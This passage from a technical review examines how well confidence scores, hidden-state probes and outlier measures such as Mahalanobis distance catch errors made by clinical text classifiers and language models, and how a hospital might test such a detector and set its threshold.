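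A lower AUROC among the remaining patients doesn't necessarily mean more errors. When a condition is rare, nearly all confident predictions are that the patient doesn't have it, so the few remaining patients who do have it are the ones the model missed. This lowers AUROC even if the overall share of wrong predictions falls. It is still a concern for clinical use, because those are the patients a safety check should catch. The team links the problem to poor calibration for patients who have the condition. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average AUROC after deferral to 0.764, but the improvement was inconsistent across conditions.

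Comparisons between uncertainty methods can also confuse how often a model is right with how well its uncertainty score finds the errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* reports a test in which AlpaCare-7B, a medical language model, deferred the least certain 20% of its cases. The error rate on the rest was 13% with the study's own method and 59% with probabilities taken directly from the logits. Most of that gap existed before deferral, when the error rates were 21% and 63%. Deferral reduced the error rate by about two-fifths with the study's method and about a sixteenth with the logits, so the new score does rank errors better, but by less than the 13% and 59% figures suggest. The study's method also uses only the model's output.

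*Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Outcome Predictions with (Large) Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers ten prediction tasks, using records from more than 6,000 patients. It reports that combining several models, or asking for several predictions in one prompt, reduced uncertainty. That reduction helps catch errors only if uncertainty falls for correct predictions and stays high for wrong ones.

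### Generative models and trained probes

Large language models that write their answers also produce vectors, usually called hidden states, at every layer. Most recent work on finding errors from hidden states uses probes rather than outlier scores. Probes are small classifiers that learn to predict from a hidden state whether the answer is wrong. To train one, someone must first mark many of the model's answers as right or wrong. An outlier score needs only a set of reference cases and, in some versions, their task labels, so no one has to record the model's errors.

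A probe's success at detecting wrong answers is not evidence that outlier analysis works, because a probe can learn any direction that separates wrong answers from right ones, even if both kinds look equally typical. An outlier score can only find errors that are unusual. Salimbeni and colleagues' distance scores, for example, barely separated wrong answers from right ones on MedMCQA.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained probes on about 21,000 answers from each of four models. The questions came from MedMCQA, MedQA (medical licensing exam questions) and two versions of PubMedQA (questions about the findings of research papers). With all the questions pooled, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.767 to 0.863.

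Pooling the question sets inflates those figures. BioMistral got 61% of the MedMCQA questions wrong but only 4.5% of those in the larger PubMedQA set, so a probe could score well just by detecting which set a question came from. The third column below shows the AUROC of a score based only on the question set, calculated from the number of errors the study reports for each set.

| Model | Probe, all questions | Question set alone | Probe, MedMCQA only | Probe, MedQA only | Token probability, all questions |
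|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.72 | 0.722 | 0.661 | 0.736 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.77 | 0.612 | 0.582 | 0.497 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.76 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.266 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.67 | 0.859 | 0.785 | 0.764 |

For PMC-LLaMA, knowing which question set an exam question comes from predicts wrong answers almost as well as the probe does. Within a single set, the probes for PMC-LLaMA and Meditron are only slightly better than guessing, but the probe for Llama-3.1 still works well. Llama-3.1 is the only general-purpose model of the four and by far the most accurate, with 21% of its answers wrong.

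The table's last column uses the probabilities of the words in the answer as a confidence measure, which needs no training. This measure did reasonably well for BioMistral and Llama-3.1 and badly for the other two models. For PMC-LLaMA, the wrong answers had higher probabilities than the right ones, though pooling may also be partly responsible for that. HaloScope and CCS, two methods that use hidden states without any error labels, scored between 0.635 and 0.756. Their requirements are closer to those of outlier analysis, but their results come from the same pooled questions.

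For someone reviewing flagged answers, the share that are actually wrong matters more than AUROC. When the probe flags enough answers to catch 90% of Llama-3.1's errors, only 41% of the flagged answers are wrong, though that is still twice the error rate among all of Llama-3.1's answers.

Probes also tend to fail on new kinds of questions. Vankadaru's team trained probes on either version of PubMedQA, and these had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.59 on MedQA. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found the same with a different model. A probe they trained on general-knowledge and arithmetic questions scored 0.512 on MedQA, and their improved version scored 0.527.

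The probes were trained on 8,000 marked MedQA answers. The ordinary probe did better on larger models, scoring 0.514 on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.700 on one with 8 billion and 0.737 on one with 32 billion. The improved version, which adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input, scored 0.838 on the 32-billion-parameter model. To train such a probe, a hospital would need thousands of marked answers to its own questions, and it would probably have to start again if the questions changed.

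Hidden states may also contain information related to reliability but not about errors. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested whether probes could detect how strong the research behind a medical claim was. Across 22 models the median AUROC was 0.718, and the probes flagged weakly supported claims with an AUROC of 0.692. When asked directly, the same models graded the evidence no better than chance. But the probes relied mostly on the wording of the claims, and they didn't carry over to other medical topics or grading systems. Weak evidence also doesn't make an answer wrong, since a model can correctly report the result of one small trial.

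### What counts as wrong

Whether flagged answers are wrong more often can depend on what the researcher compares them with. In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) had a large language model read reports of heart scans and classify the narrowing of each coronary artery into one of six categories. Their best uncertainty score, which used only the model's output, was the smallest gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at any point in the answer.

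Radiologists who read the same reports disagreed with the language model on 110 of 1,077 arteries, nearly always by a single category. A statistical model that used only the severity of the narrowing, the amount of calcium and the artery's name predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.805. Adding the uncertainty score raised the AUROC by 0.06. The confidence that the language model stated when asked was also related to errors, but less strongly.

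The team then compared the extracted values with a later, more accurate test, in which doctors inject dye into the arteries. Here the uncertainty score added only 0.01, which could easily be chance. In a subset with both comparisons, the later test contradicted 42 of the model's values, but the model had extracted 38 of those correctly from the report. In those 38 cases, the error came from the scan or its interpretation and had little to do with the model's uncertainty about the text. An outlier score calculated from the text alone would have the same problem.

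### What hidden states add to the output

Most studies of hidden states report how well a probe works alone. A hospital that already has the model's output needs to know how much better it could find errors by also examining the hidden states. Li, Ma and Wang tested this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (October 2026).

They first built the strongest detector they could without hidden states. It combined five kinds of information: the answer itself, its length and format, its full text, the question, and signals from generation, such as token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They then added a probe's score and measured the change in AUROC on the same test questions. They trained both detectors on answers already marked right or wrong.

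| Task and model | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Llama often explained its choice on the multiple-choice questions, but the output-only detector in the table received only the selected option. When the team gave it the full response, it improved, and the gain from hidden states shrank from 0.060 to 0.039. On open answers, a better way of reading Qwen's hidden states raised the AUROC for hidden states alone from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the output was still only about 0.004.

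The questions were about cybersecurity. In the open task, the model had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it included a number that wasn't in the catalogue. The number alone predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983, so hidden states could add almost nothing. Errors on clinical questions are rarely this easy to detect from the answer alone, so the gain of 0.004 from hidden states isn't a good guide to medical text. The multiple-choice task is closer to a clinical classifier that picks from fixed labels, but its figures come from two models and one subject.

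The way of testing does carry over. A detector that works well alone may mostly repeat what the output already shows, and a weak output-only baseline makes hidden states look more useful than they are. When the team removed the generation signals from both detectors, the apparent gain from hidden states went up even though the combined detector got worse. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports another non-medical test, in which a probe predicted from hidden states whether an answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, while a language model given only the visible text scored 0.770.

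No one has run the same comparison with an outlier score on clinical notes. The closest results come from Vazhentsev's team, who used HUQ-2 to combine Mahalanobis distance with softmax confidence. This improved on softmax confidence alone in two of the three large tasks. The gains are large enough to be useful, but softmax confidence is a much simpler baseline than the five-part detector in the cybersecurity test.

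## Errors that are not flagged and sound predictions that are

Plain Mahalanobis distance did no better than softmax confidence on the three large medical datasets in Vazhentsev's study, perhaps partly because distance measures something other than error. Li and colleagues make a related criticism of out-of-distribution detection, arguing that an atypical representation doesn't show that an input came from a different distribution.

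### Atypical representations and foreign inputs

High accuracy does not prevent this. The classifier that placed dogs in the same region as cats got 95% of its familiar images right, because classifying those images did not require a feature that separates the two animals.

Distance can also fail when the classifier has learned a useful feature, because the score mixes it with hundreds of useless ones. Li's group measured this effect in four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using three sets of foreign images. They computed principal components from familiar and foreign images together and kept the number of components (32, 64, 128 or 256) that gave Mahalanobis distance its best result. Keeping only these components raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

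A hospital could not use that procedure, because it requires the foreign images to choose the directions. The choice also didn't generalize from one foreign set to another. In one network, the directions that worked best for one set made detection worse on the other two.

Li and colleagues also tried the obvious fixes. Adding distance to softmax confidence helped on some image sets but not on others. The largest model they tested, pre-trained on internet-scale data, still had an error of over 5% that no score based on its representations could remove. They also trained a classifier to recognize keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the third class. It put bottles and cans in the third class but not hamsters and mice, which were too similar to porcupines.

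Their one test on language used confidence-type scores. The model judged whether one sentence follows from another, and they set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar pairs. The same threshold also accepted about 95% of pairs from SNLI, a set based on image captions, and 83 to 88% of pairs from QNLI, which matches questions with sentences from Wikipedia.

### Wrong predictions as the target

SNLI uses the same three labels as the model's training data, so the model may well have answered most of those pairs correctly. If so, accepting them was right for a clinician, who mostly wants to find errors. Distance can still help find errors if the model is wrong more often on atypical reports.

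Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, give the best evidence that they are. They define the atypicality of an input $x$ as

$$a(x) = -\max_y \log P(x \mid y)$$

and estimate it with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance matrix. Apart from a constant and a factor of one half, that is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. They then sorted inputs by both atypicality and confidence. Among inputs with similar confidence, the model was less accurate on the atypical ones and more overconfident. Accuracy also fell as atypicality rose for image classifiers, for a RoBERTa model that judged sentence pairs, and for a large language model that classified reviews, questions and news. (For the large language model, they used the improbability of the prompt instead of a distance.)

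The comparison between predictions of similar confidence matters most, because a hospital already has the model's confidence scores. Yuksekgonul's group also proved a version of the result for logistic regression on Gaussian data. In that setting, overconfidence grows with distance from the centre of the data, and the effect is larger when there is less training data. Real representations may not follow that model, but the proof makes the pattern less likely to be an accident of a few datasets.

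Familiar inputs that a model misclassifies also tend to look foreign. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) reports that, on small photographs, every detector it tested was much better at telling foreign images from familiar ones when the model had classified the familiar ones correctly.

A method that detects foreign inputs well may still be poor at detecting errors. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that many popular methods for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection made it harder to tell wrong predictions from right ones. The methods lowered confidence on familiar images that the network had classified correctly, which brought their scores closer to those of misclassified images.

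Zhu's group trace the conflict to the best possible rule for each job. To avoid errors, a system should reject an input when the probability of its most likely label is low:

$$\max_k P(y=k \mid x) < t$$

To exclude foreign inputs, it should reject an input that is much likelier under the foreign distribution than under the familiar one:

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}{p(x \mid \text{foreign})} < t'$$

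A prostate report that falls between grades 3 and 4 may still be of a very common kind. A rule that rejects uncertain predictions would exclude it, but a rule that rejects only unusual inputs would keep it. *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) found the same difference with images. Of the methods it tested, softmax confidence was the best at finding misclassified images but not at finding foreign ones.

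The reply is therefore sound, but it supports using atypicality alongside confidence, not instead of it. It is also little help in estimating how many errors a hospital would catch. Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 reports and gets 20% wrong among the 100 most atypical and 4% wrong among the other 900. An atypical report is five times as likely to be misclassified, but flagging those 100 reports catches only 20 errors and misses 36. The other 80 flags fall on correct predictions.

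### Intensive-care records

An early clinical test by Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), reported in *Trust Issues*, had poor results. They predicted death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care, using tables of measurements rather than notes. The data covered 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III and 38,072 from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals. They calculated 588 features per stay from 14 variables such as heart rate and blood glucose.

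Their uncertainty scores came from logistic regression, single neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout, a network with random weights and three kinds of ensemble. They also used two methods that model the training data directly: a probabilistic form of principal component analysis, and an autoencoder, which compresses each record, rebuilds it and measures the error. Most of the mortality models reached an AUROC of about 0.85.

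The team then left one group of patients out of training at a time and checked whether the scores singled out that group. The scores singled out only newborns. The table gives results from MIMIC-III, and its last column shows how well a single neural network predicted death in the group left out of its training.

| Group left out of training | Features that differ from other patients | Detected as unfamiliar | AUROC for predicting death |
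|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 70% | Yes | 0.35 |
| Elective admissions | 64% | No | 0.88 |
| Emergency admissions | 59% | No | 0.74 |
| Kidney failure | 57% | No | 0.78 |
| Black patients | 51% | No | 0.84 |
| Thyroid disorders | 39% | No | 0.81 |
| Men | 30% | No | 0.85 |

The scores did not detect men, Black patients or elective admissions as outliers. Ulmer and colleagues present this as a failure, and as a test of OOD detection it is one. It seems less serious as a failure to warn of errors, because the network predicted death about as well for these groups as for patients in general. The network did worse than chance on newborns, the group that the scores did detect.

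Emergency admissions are the main problem. When they were left out of training, performance dropped a good deal, and the outlier scores were barely better than guessing at recognising these patients. The authors warn that a hospital using such a model would get confident, poor predictions and might not notice until several patients had been treated. Some of the drop probably comes from having less training data, since emergency admissions made up 87% of the data.

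The team also corrupted the records by multiplying one feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The score should rise as the value becomes more extreme, but for most of the models it fell, so they became more confident as the error grew. The team's explanation is that a neural network divides the space of possible records into regions with no outer edge, so a record pushed far out in one direction usually ends up far from any boundary. The two methods that model the data directly did not have this problem.

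Later work solved part of this problem. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) compared 24 detectors on eICU and MIMIC-IV, including Mahalanobis distance, which Ulmer's team hadn't tried. With a residual network, Mahalanobis distance separated the two databases with an AUROC of 0.969 when the model was trained on eICU and 0.997 when it was trained on MIMIC-IV. Softmax confidence from the same network trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.195, so the network was usually more confident about eICU patients than about MIMIC-IV patients. With a transformer, the architecture that language models use, softmax confidence scored 0.661.

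Patient groups within one database remained hard to tell apart. With the residual network, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.516 and 0.554 for separating patients by age and 0.584 by ethnicity. It did better, at 0.740, when the model was trained on patients from one intensive-care unit and tested on patients from others.

Together, the two studies show how a very good detector could produce thousands of useless flags. Ulmer's team had also tested models trained on one database on the other, and most predicted death there with an AUROC of 0.87, slightly better than on their own database. A detector like the one in the later study would flag nearly every patient from the other database, although the model ranked their risks well. The comparison is rough, since the studies used different releases of MIMIC and prepared the data differently. AUROC also doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are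 too high or too low overall.

### Confident errors inside a cluster

The opposite failure is a wrong prediction for a report that looks ordinary. The misplaced report, which no distance or confidence score flagged, had an error in its text, but a report with correct text can end up in the same position.

If two reports have the same representation, the final layer gives them the same probabilities and every distance score gives them the same value. If one prediction is right and the other is wrong, no formula applied to that representation can separate them. Whatever distinguished the two texts disappeared in an earlier layer. This happens when the representations of dogs lie on top of those of cats, or when the model has learned to ignore the one decisive phrase in a report. Only something that still has the missing information can help, such as an earlier layer, another model or a person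 reading the report.

Shortcuts are a likely source of such errors in clinical text. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the outcome in the training data, such as the layout of the note, instead of the patient's condition. Thousands of notes usually share the same layout, so a prediction that depends on it can be wrong, confident and typical.

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) looked for features of this kind inside two clinical encoders, ClinicalBERT and Clinical-Longformer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrote each token's vector as a combination of 64 features from a dictionary of 8,192. A language model then described what the ten passages that most strongly activated each feature had in common.

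Many features corresponded to clinical ideas such as kidney failure or walking without help. Others responded to line breaks, separators between list items, section markers, or the placeholders that de-identification software substitutes for names and dates. Mu and Chen labelled every feature three times, and treated one as an artefact only if they labelled it each time as marking formatting or de-identification and as unrelated to mortality.

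They next fine-tuned the encoders to predict death within 30 days of discharge, using 49,832 notes from MIMIC-IV. At each token they subtracted the artefact features from the vector $h_t$ before passing it on:

$$\tilde h_t = h_t - \sum_{j \in \text{artefacts}} z_{t,j}\, w_j$$

Here $z_{t,j}$ is how strongly feature $j$ is active at token $t$, and $w_j$ is that feature's direction in the representation. In one real note, the ordinary model confidently predicted death for a patient who survived the 30 days. Removing the artefact features while keeping the clinical features corrected the prediction.

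One note can't show how common such errors are. The overall results suggest that format matters, but not greatly. In the best case for ClinicalBERT, the AUROC rose from 0.832 to 0.858. AUROC rose clearly in four of the eight main comparisons and fell slightly in three. A matched experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause, because blocking artefact features improved the predictions while blocking the same number of mortality-related features made them worse. All the notes came from one hospital, and no clinician checked the labels. Mu and Chen caution that some of the features they removed may carry real clinical information.

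### Sound predictions that look unusual

The same format features could produce false flags. If a hospital changes its discharge template, every new note has different section markers and line breaks. Any distance that includes the directions for these features will tend to rise for all the new notes, including those the model still processes correctly. Mu and Chen didn't calculate outlier scores, so this is an inference from the presence of the features. An analyst could subtract the artefact features before measuring the distance, though nobody appears to have tested this.

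A flag on a new template can still be correct. If the model has been using the old layout as a shortcut, its predictions may get worse when the layout changes. The distance is the same whether or not they do, so the analyst has to check the error rate on the new notes.

Variety in writing style can distort an outlier score even when nothing has changed. Li and colleagues give the example of a dataset with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. A model that captures how common each breed is will rate a typical dog as about 100 times more unusual than a typical cat, because the dogs are spread over many more breeds. The same could happen with clinical notes. If one department dictates freely and another fills in a form, an ordinary note from the first may have fewer close neighbours than a note about a rare disease from the second.

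Copied text probably causes both missed errors and false alarms, although direct measurements are lacking. If a doctor pastes a page of old laboratory results into a note, the note may get a high outlier score even though the diagnosis is clear. But if the training set includes an earlier note on the same patient, a copy of that note with one new sentence will get a low score because it has a very close neighbour, even if the new sentence reverses the diagnosis.

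Rare classes are the most predictable source of false flags. Yuksekgonul's group defines the atypicality of a class as $-\log P(y)$, which depends only on how common the class is. It is about 0.4 for the prostate reports with primary grade 3 and 3.5 for those with grade 5. The group found that predictions for rare classes were less accurate and more overconfident, so extra attention to these classes makes sense on average. On the prostate reports, though, four of the five models classified nearly every grade-5 test report correctly.

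Flagging sound predictions wastes limited reviewing time. Suppose a clinician can review 5% of reports and the score ranks every grade-5 report above the rest. Grade-5 reports make up 3% of the total, so they would take up three-fifths of the reviews, even though the model was right about almost all of them.

### Differences between groups of patients

Patients from small groups can be atypical simply because the training data includes few people like them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say that their measure covers rare groups within the training population as well as inputs from outside it. The score may therefore flag too many correct predictions for a minority, or miss too many incorrect ones.

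Most of the evidence concerns confidence scores and models that abstain, not distances. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstention usually raised average accuracy but could widen gaps between groups, and in some cases lowered accuracy for the worse-off group. These harms were greatest where the model relied on a misleading correlation. Even when accuracy improved for every group, it improved most for groups that already had high accuracy.

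A made-up example shows how that can happen. Two groups have 100 patients each, and the model is wrong about 10 in the first and 30 in the second. It withholds the 20 least confident predictions in each group, which include 8 errors in each case. Accuracy on the remaining 80 patients rises from 90% to 97.5% in the first group and from 70% to 72.5% in the second. The gap grows from 20 points to 25 because most of the errors in the second group were confident predictions.

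Gaps of this kind have appeared in real data, though not in clinical notes. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that abstaining on uncertain cases improved a model's overall performance at predicting income. But the share of high earners the model missed still differed between groups by up to 40 percentage points, with the largest gap between white men and Black women.

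*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that uncertainty often concentrates in under-represented groups. In its version of abstention, the decision-maker doesn't see the model's prediction for an uncertain case, so members of these groups get less of whatever benefit the model offers. A hospital can avoid this loss by showing the prediction with the flag.

Flag rates don't always differ between groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how school pupils will answer questions, with abstention set at about 20% overall. The abstention rate was 19–22% for every gender category, but it rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones.

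The intensive-care results also suggest, indirectly, that Mahalanobis distance should flag younger and older patients at similar rates. When its AUROC for separating patients by age is close to 0.5, it gives both groups much the same scores. This inference is weaker if only the top few per cent of scores are flagged, since AUROC describes the whole ranking. This AUROC also does not show whether the score catches each group's errors equally well.

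Yuksekgonul's group used atypicality to adjust a skin-lesion classifier's probabilities, and performance improved across skin tones even though the method had no information about skin tone.

There is much less direct evidence from medicine. Clinical models already perform worse for some patient groups before anyone adds abstention. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes chest X-ray classifiers that missed disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients and in poorer patients. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* reviewed 42 studies and found 63 fairness measures, only 19 of them designed for health care, and it lists uncertainty among the neglected subjects. No study appears to have measured whether outlier flags on clinical notes widen or narrow the gaps between patient groups.

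One possible remedy changes how the model is trained, and another changes when it abstains. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* reports that training a model to be similarly accurate for every group largely solved the problem, because abstention then helped all of them. This requires group labels during training. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a system that uses the broader group to settle cases from a small subgroup, and abstains only when there is enough data to reject both possible answers. This avoids flagging people just because their subgroup is small, but it assumes that the broader group is a fair guide to the subgroup.

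Separate thresholds are simpler, and *Knowing When to Defer* suggests them for anyone who wants every group to have the same abstention rate. But equal rates wouldn't necessarily be fair to patients. In the made-up example, the model abstained on 20% of each group, yet 22 errors remained in the second group and 2 in the first.

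## Testing a detector and setting its threshold

The outlier score that works best varies between datasets, so a hospital can't choose a detector (a score plus a threshold) from published results alone. It has to test the candidates on its own reports, and it needs enough reports to choose the settings on one set and evaluate them on another.

### Five steps

1. Fit the score on training reports. For Mahalanobis distance, this means estimating the class centres and the covariance matrix.
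2. Choose the settings on validation reports, including the layer, the number of neighbours and any weight between distance and confidence.
3. Build test groups that resemble the unusual reports the hospital expects to receive.
4. Set the threshold on fresh reports that played no part in fitting the score or choosing its settings.
5. Measure the result once, on reports that nobody has used for anything else.

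A threshold set on the training reports will be too low, because those reports score lower than new ones. Suppose the 768 numbers in each representation were perfectly Gaussian and an analyst estimated one covariance matrix from 2,060 training reports, about as many as in the prostate study. The squared distances of those reports would average about 768. New reports from the same population would average about 1,230, because the matrix partly fits chance variation in the training reports. A threshold that flagged 1% of the training reports would flag nearly every new one.

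All of a patient's reports should go into the same group, since notes on one patient often share copied text. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) also put each rare condition in only one group. Their classifier recognised 26 common skin conditions from photographs, and they wanted it to flag 199 rare ones. They put 68 of the rare conditions in the training set, 66 in the validation set and 65 in the test set. The test therefore measured whether the detector could flag conditions absent from its training data. They note that this may understate performance in practice, where some rare conditions will have appeared in training.

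### Separate tests for foreign reports and wrong predictions

Researchers who work on foreign inputs usually say they want to catch a classifier's failures. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that most of them instead test whether a score separates one dataset from another. That test uses labels that mark each case as familiar or foreign, whereas a test of catching failures uses labels that mark each prediction as right or wrong.

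Labels that mark foreign inputs can disagree almost completely with labels that mark wrong predictions. In *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, a model trained to tell two types of lung cancer apart named the type correctly on 98.6% of 700 squamous cell slides from other organs. A detector that flagged all 700 slides as foreign would flag about 690 correct predictions.

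In other cases, a change of source lowers the model's performance. The classifier in *Uncertainty-aware automatic TNM staging classification for [18F] Fluorodeoxyglucose PET-CT reports* got all four of its labels right on 84% of reports from its own hospital and 79% of external ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* describes a much larger drop, with a model's AUROC falling from 0.994 to 0.723 when the image acquisition method changed. A hospital can determine which of these situations it is in only by using the error labels.

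For the error test, Jaeger's group recommend averaging the error rate among unflagged cases over every possible threshold. AUROC can mislead here because some methods, such as Monte Carlo dropout, change the predictions as well as the scores. A method that makes the classifier worse can get a higher AUROC for finding mistakes if the mistakes it adds are easy to spot.

One study compared scores on six image collections with several kinds of change. On tissue slides that differed from the training slides, the average error rate with a vision transformer was 6.3% for softmax confidence and 9.5% for Mahalanobis distance. Dropout was slightly better than softmax confidence on familiar slides, but its average error rate on the changed slides was 30.4%. Mahalanobis distance did best mainly when the foreign images showed something from an entirely different class. No method beat softmax confidence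 across the whole range of tests.

For the foreign-input test, the same group suggest leaving out familiar cases that the classifier gets wrong. Otherwise, ranking those mistakes as ordinary improves a score's test result.

Limited numerical precision can make softmax confidence look worse at finding errors than it is. Computers often store probabilities with too few digits to separate very confident predictions, so many round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. In one test, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for finding errors from 0.859 to 0.949. Analysts should make this change before comparing distance with confidence.

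### Realistic test groups: the Amsterdam example

Any detector can separate prostate reports from recipes. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, set out guidelines for building harder groups that a hospital could plausibly meet. They recommend three kinds:

- patients outside fixed inclusion criteria, such as an age limit
- patients outside criteria that can change during a stay, such as the treatment they are receiving
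- patients with a new disease, or one that is rare in the training data

A hospital can often find such patients among the records it excluded before training. If there are too few, it can withhold a group of patients from training and fit a new detector without them.

The team tried this on tables of intensive-care measurements from Amsterdam University Medical Centers. The task was to predict whether a patient would die or return to intensive care within seven days of discharge, so the reference cases were patients on their last day in the unit. The team compared six detectors that model the data directly and ignore the classifier's confidence. One was a normalizing flow, which learns to transform the training data into a bell-shaped distribution and then estimates how probable a new record is.

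Remaining length of stay provided a graded test of the detectors. Patients far from discharge are sicker and should look less like the reference cases, so a good score should separate them more easily the further they are from going home. Five of the six detectors followed this pattern, and the flow already separated patients four to five days from discharge nearly perfectly. Its AUROC for detecting patients on drugs that support the heart or blood pressure was as high as 0.97 to 0.98.

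For the new disease, the team used 130 patients with confirmed COVID-19 and 140 with suspected COVID-19. The flow's AUROC was above 0.90 for both groups. Three other models (an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis) had AUROCs above 0.70 for the confirmed patients.

The detectors did well at finding foreign patients, but the study didn't measure whether predictions for those patients were wrong. The COVID-19 result may also partly reflect other changes over time. The published Amsterdam records run from 2003 to 2016, and if the reference patients came from those years, more than the disease had changed by 2020. Some groups were very small. Most detectors identified patients who had died in the unit more easily than those who moved to another hospital's intensive care, but only ten patients had died.

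The best detector also does not carry over to other hospitals. In a later benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, a flow separated eICU patients from MIMIC-IV patients with an AUROC of 1.000. When they trained a flow on MIMIC-IV patients from one intensive-care unit and tested it on patients from other units, its AUROC was 0.318, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Zadorozhny and colleagues leave open how to combine results from several groups into one choice of detector.

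### Matching groups for clinical text

The same plan works for reports, though nobody appears to have published a full set of such groups for outlier scores on clinical text. A hospital with the prostate classifier could use these:

| Kind of group | Suitable reports | Is the correct grade in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside fixed criteria | Reports dropped before training because no grade was assignable | No |
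| Outside changing criteria | Preliminary reports that still lack a final diagnosis | Sometimes |
| Withheld disease | Sarcomas written up on the prostate template | No |
| Another source | Reports from a hospital that supplied no training data | Usually |
| Later period | The most recent year's reports | Usually |
| Damaged text | Ordinary reports with every mention of the grade deleted | No |

How to evaluate the detector depends on the last column. If the text doesn't contain the correct grade, the classifier's answer is at best a guess, and the detector should flag every report. If the text does contain it, the analyst should count the classifier's errors before treating an unflagged report as a miss.

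Clinical studies have already used parts of this plan. *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (2025) describes a set of MIMIC-IV notes on disease types that its team withheld from training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, experts checked that the foreign texts were clinically plausible, and the team avoided nonsense text because it is trivial to flag. For a model that sorts mouth lesions, for example, the team used complaints about loose dentures and jaw pain.

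Withholding a disease to test a detector takes more work with a fine-tuned language model than with tabular data. If the classifier was trained on sarcoma reports, its representation may have adapted to them, even if the analyst leaves them out when calculating the class centres. A fair test requires fine-tuning the model again without those reports.

### What reviewers would find

Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 reports and misclassifies 4% of them, or 400. The detector flags 500 reports, which contain 30% of the errors.

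| | Review of flagged reports | Random review |
|---|---|---|
| Reports reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Errors found | 120 | 20 |
| Share of reviewed reports that are wrong | 24% | 4% |
| Errors among the other 9,500 | 280 | 380 |
| Error rate among the other 9,500 | 2.9% | 4% |

A reviewer who checks the 500 flagged predictions finds six times as many errors as with random review, although 380 of the 500 are correct. A clinician who treated unflagged reports as safe would still face an error rate of 2.9%, down only from 4%.

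The analyst should also count the errors among the 500 least confident predictions. If there are 140, the outlier score isn't worth using alone, though it may still flag some errors that aren't among those 500.

Estimating these figures precisely requires a large test set. With 1,000 reports and the same rates, there would be 40 errors, and the detector would flag 12 of them. The true share of errors it catches could be from about a sixth to a little under half.

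Reviewers also have to read some unflagged reports. If they check only flagged ones, the hospital will learn that 24% of flagged predictions are wrong but not how many errors the detector missed. Reviewers would find about 15 errors in a random sample of 500 unflagged reports, enough to roughly estimate the total missed.

### A fixed workload or a target accuracy

If reviewers can read 500 reports in every 10,000, the threshold is the score that 5% of new reports exceed. This makes the workload predictable but doesn't control the error rate among the remaining reports.

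A hospital can instead fix the accuracy and let the workload vary. Peluso, Danciu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning uncertainty quantification for clinical text classification*, did this for cancer pathology reports from US registries, with a target of 97% accuracy, roughly what human registrars achieve. They trained their models on 1.86 million reports from five registries, set thresholds on about 398,000 more, and applied those thresholds unchanged to 371,820 reports from after 2017. They computed all their scores from the models' output probabilities, and generally withheld the fewest reports when they used the gap between the two highest.

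On the newer reports, accuracy on the retained ones was above 97% for every task, but many reports were rejected on the harder tasks. The best method kept only 31% of reports for tumour type, which had several hundred possible codes. For the exact site within an organ, 138,949 reports (37%) were kept at 98% accuracy in one comparison, and the rest were sent to people. Because accuracy was a point above the required 97%, the threshold was stricter than necessary.

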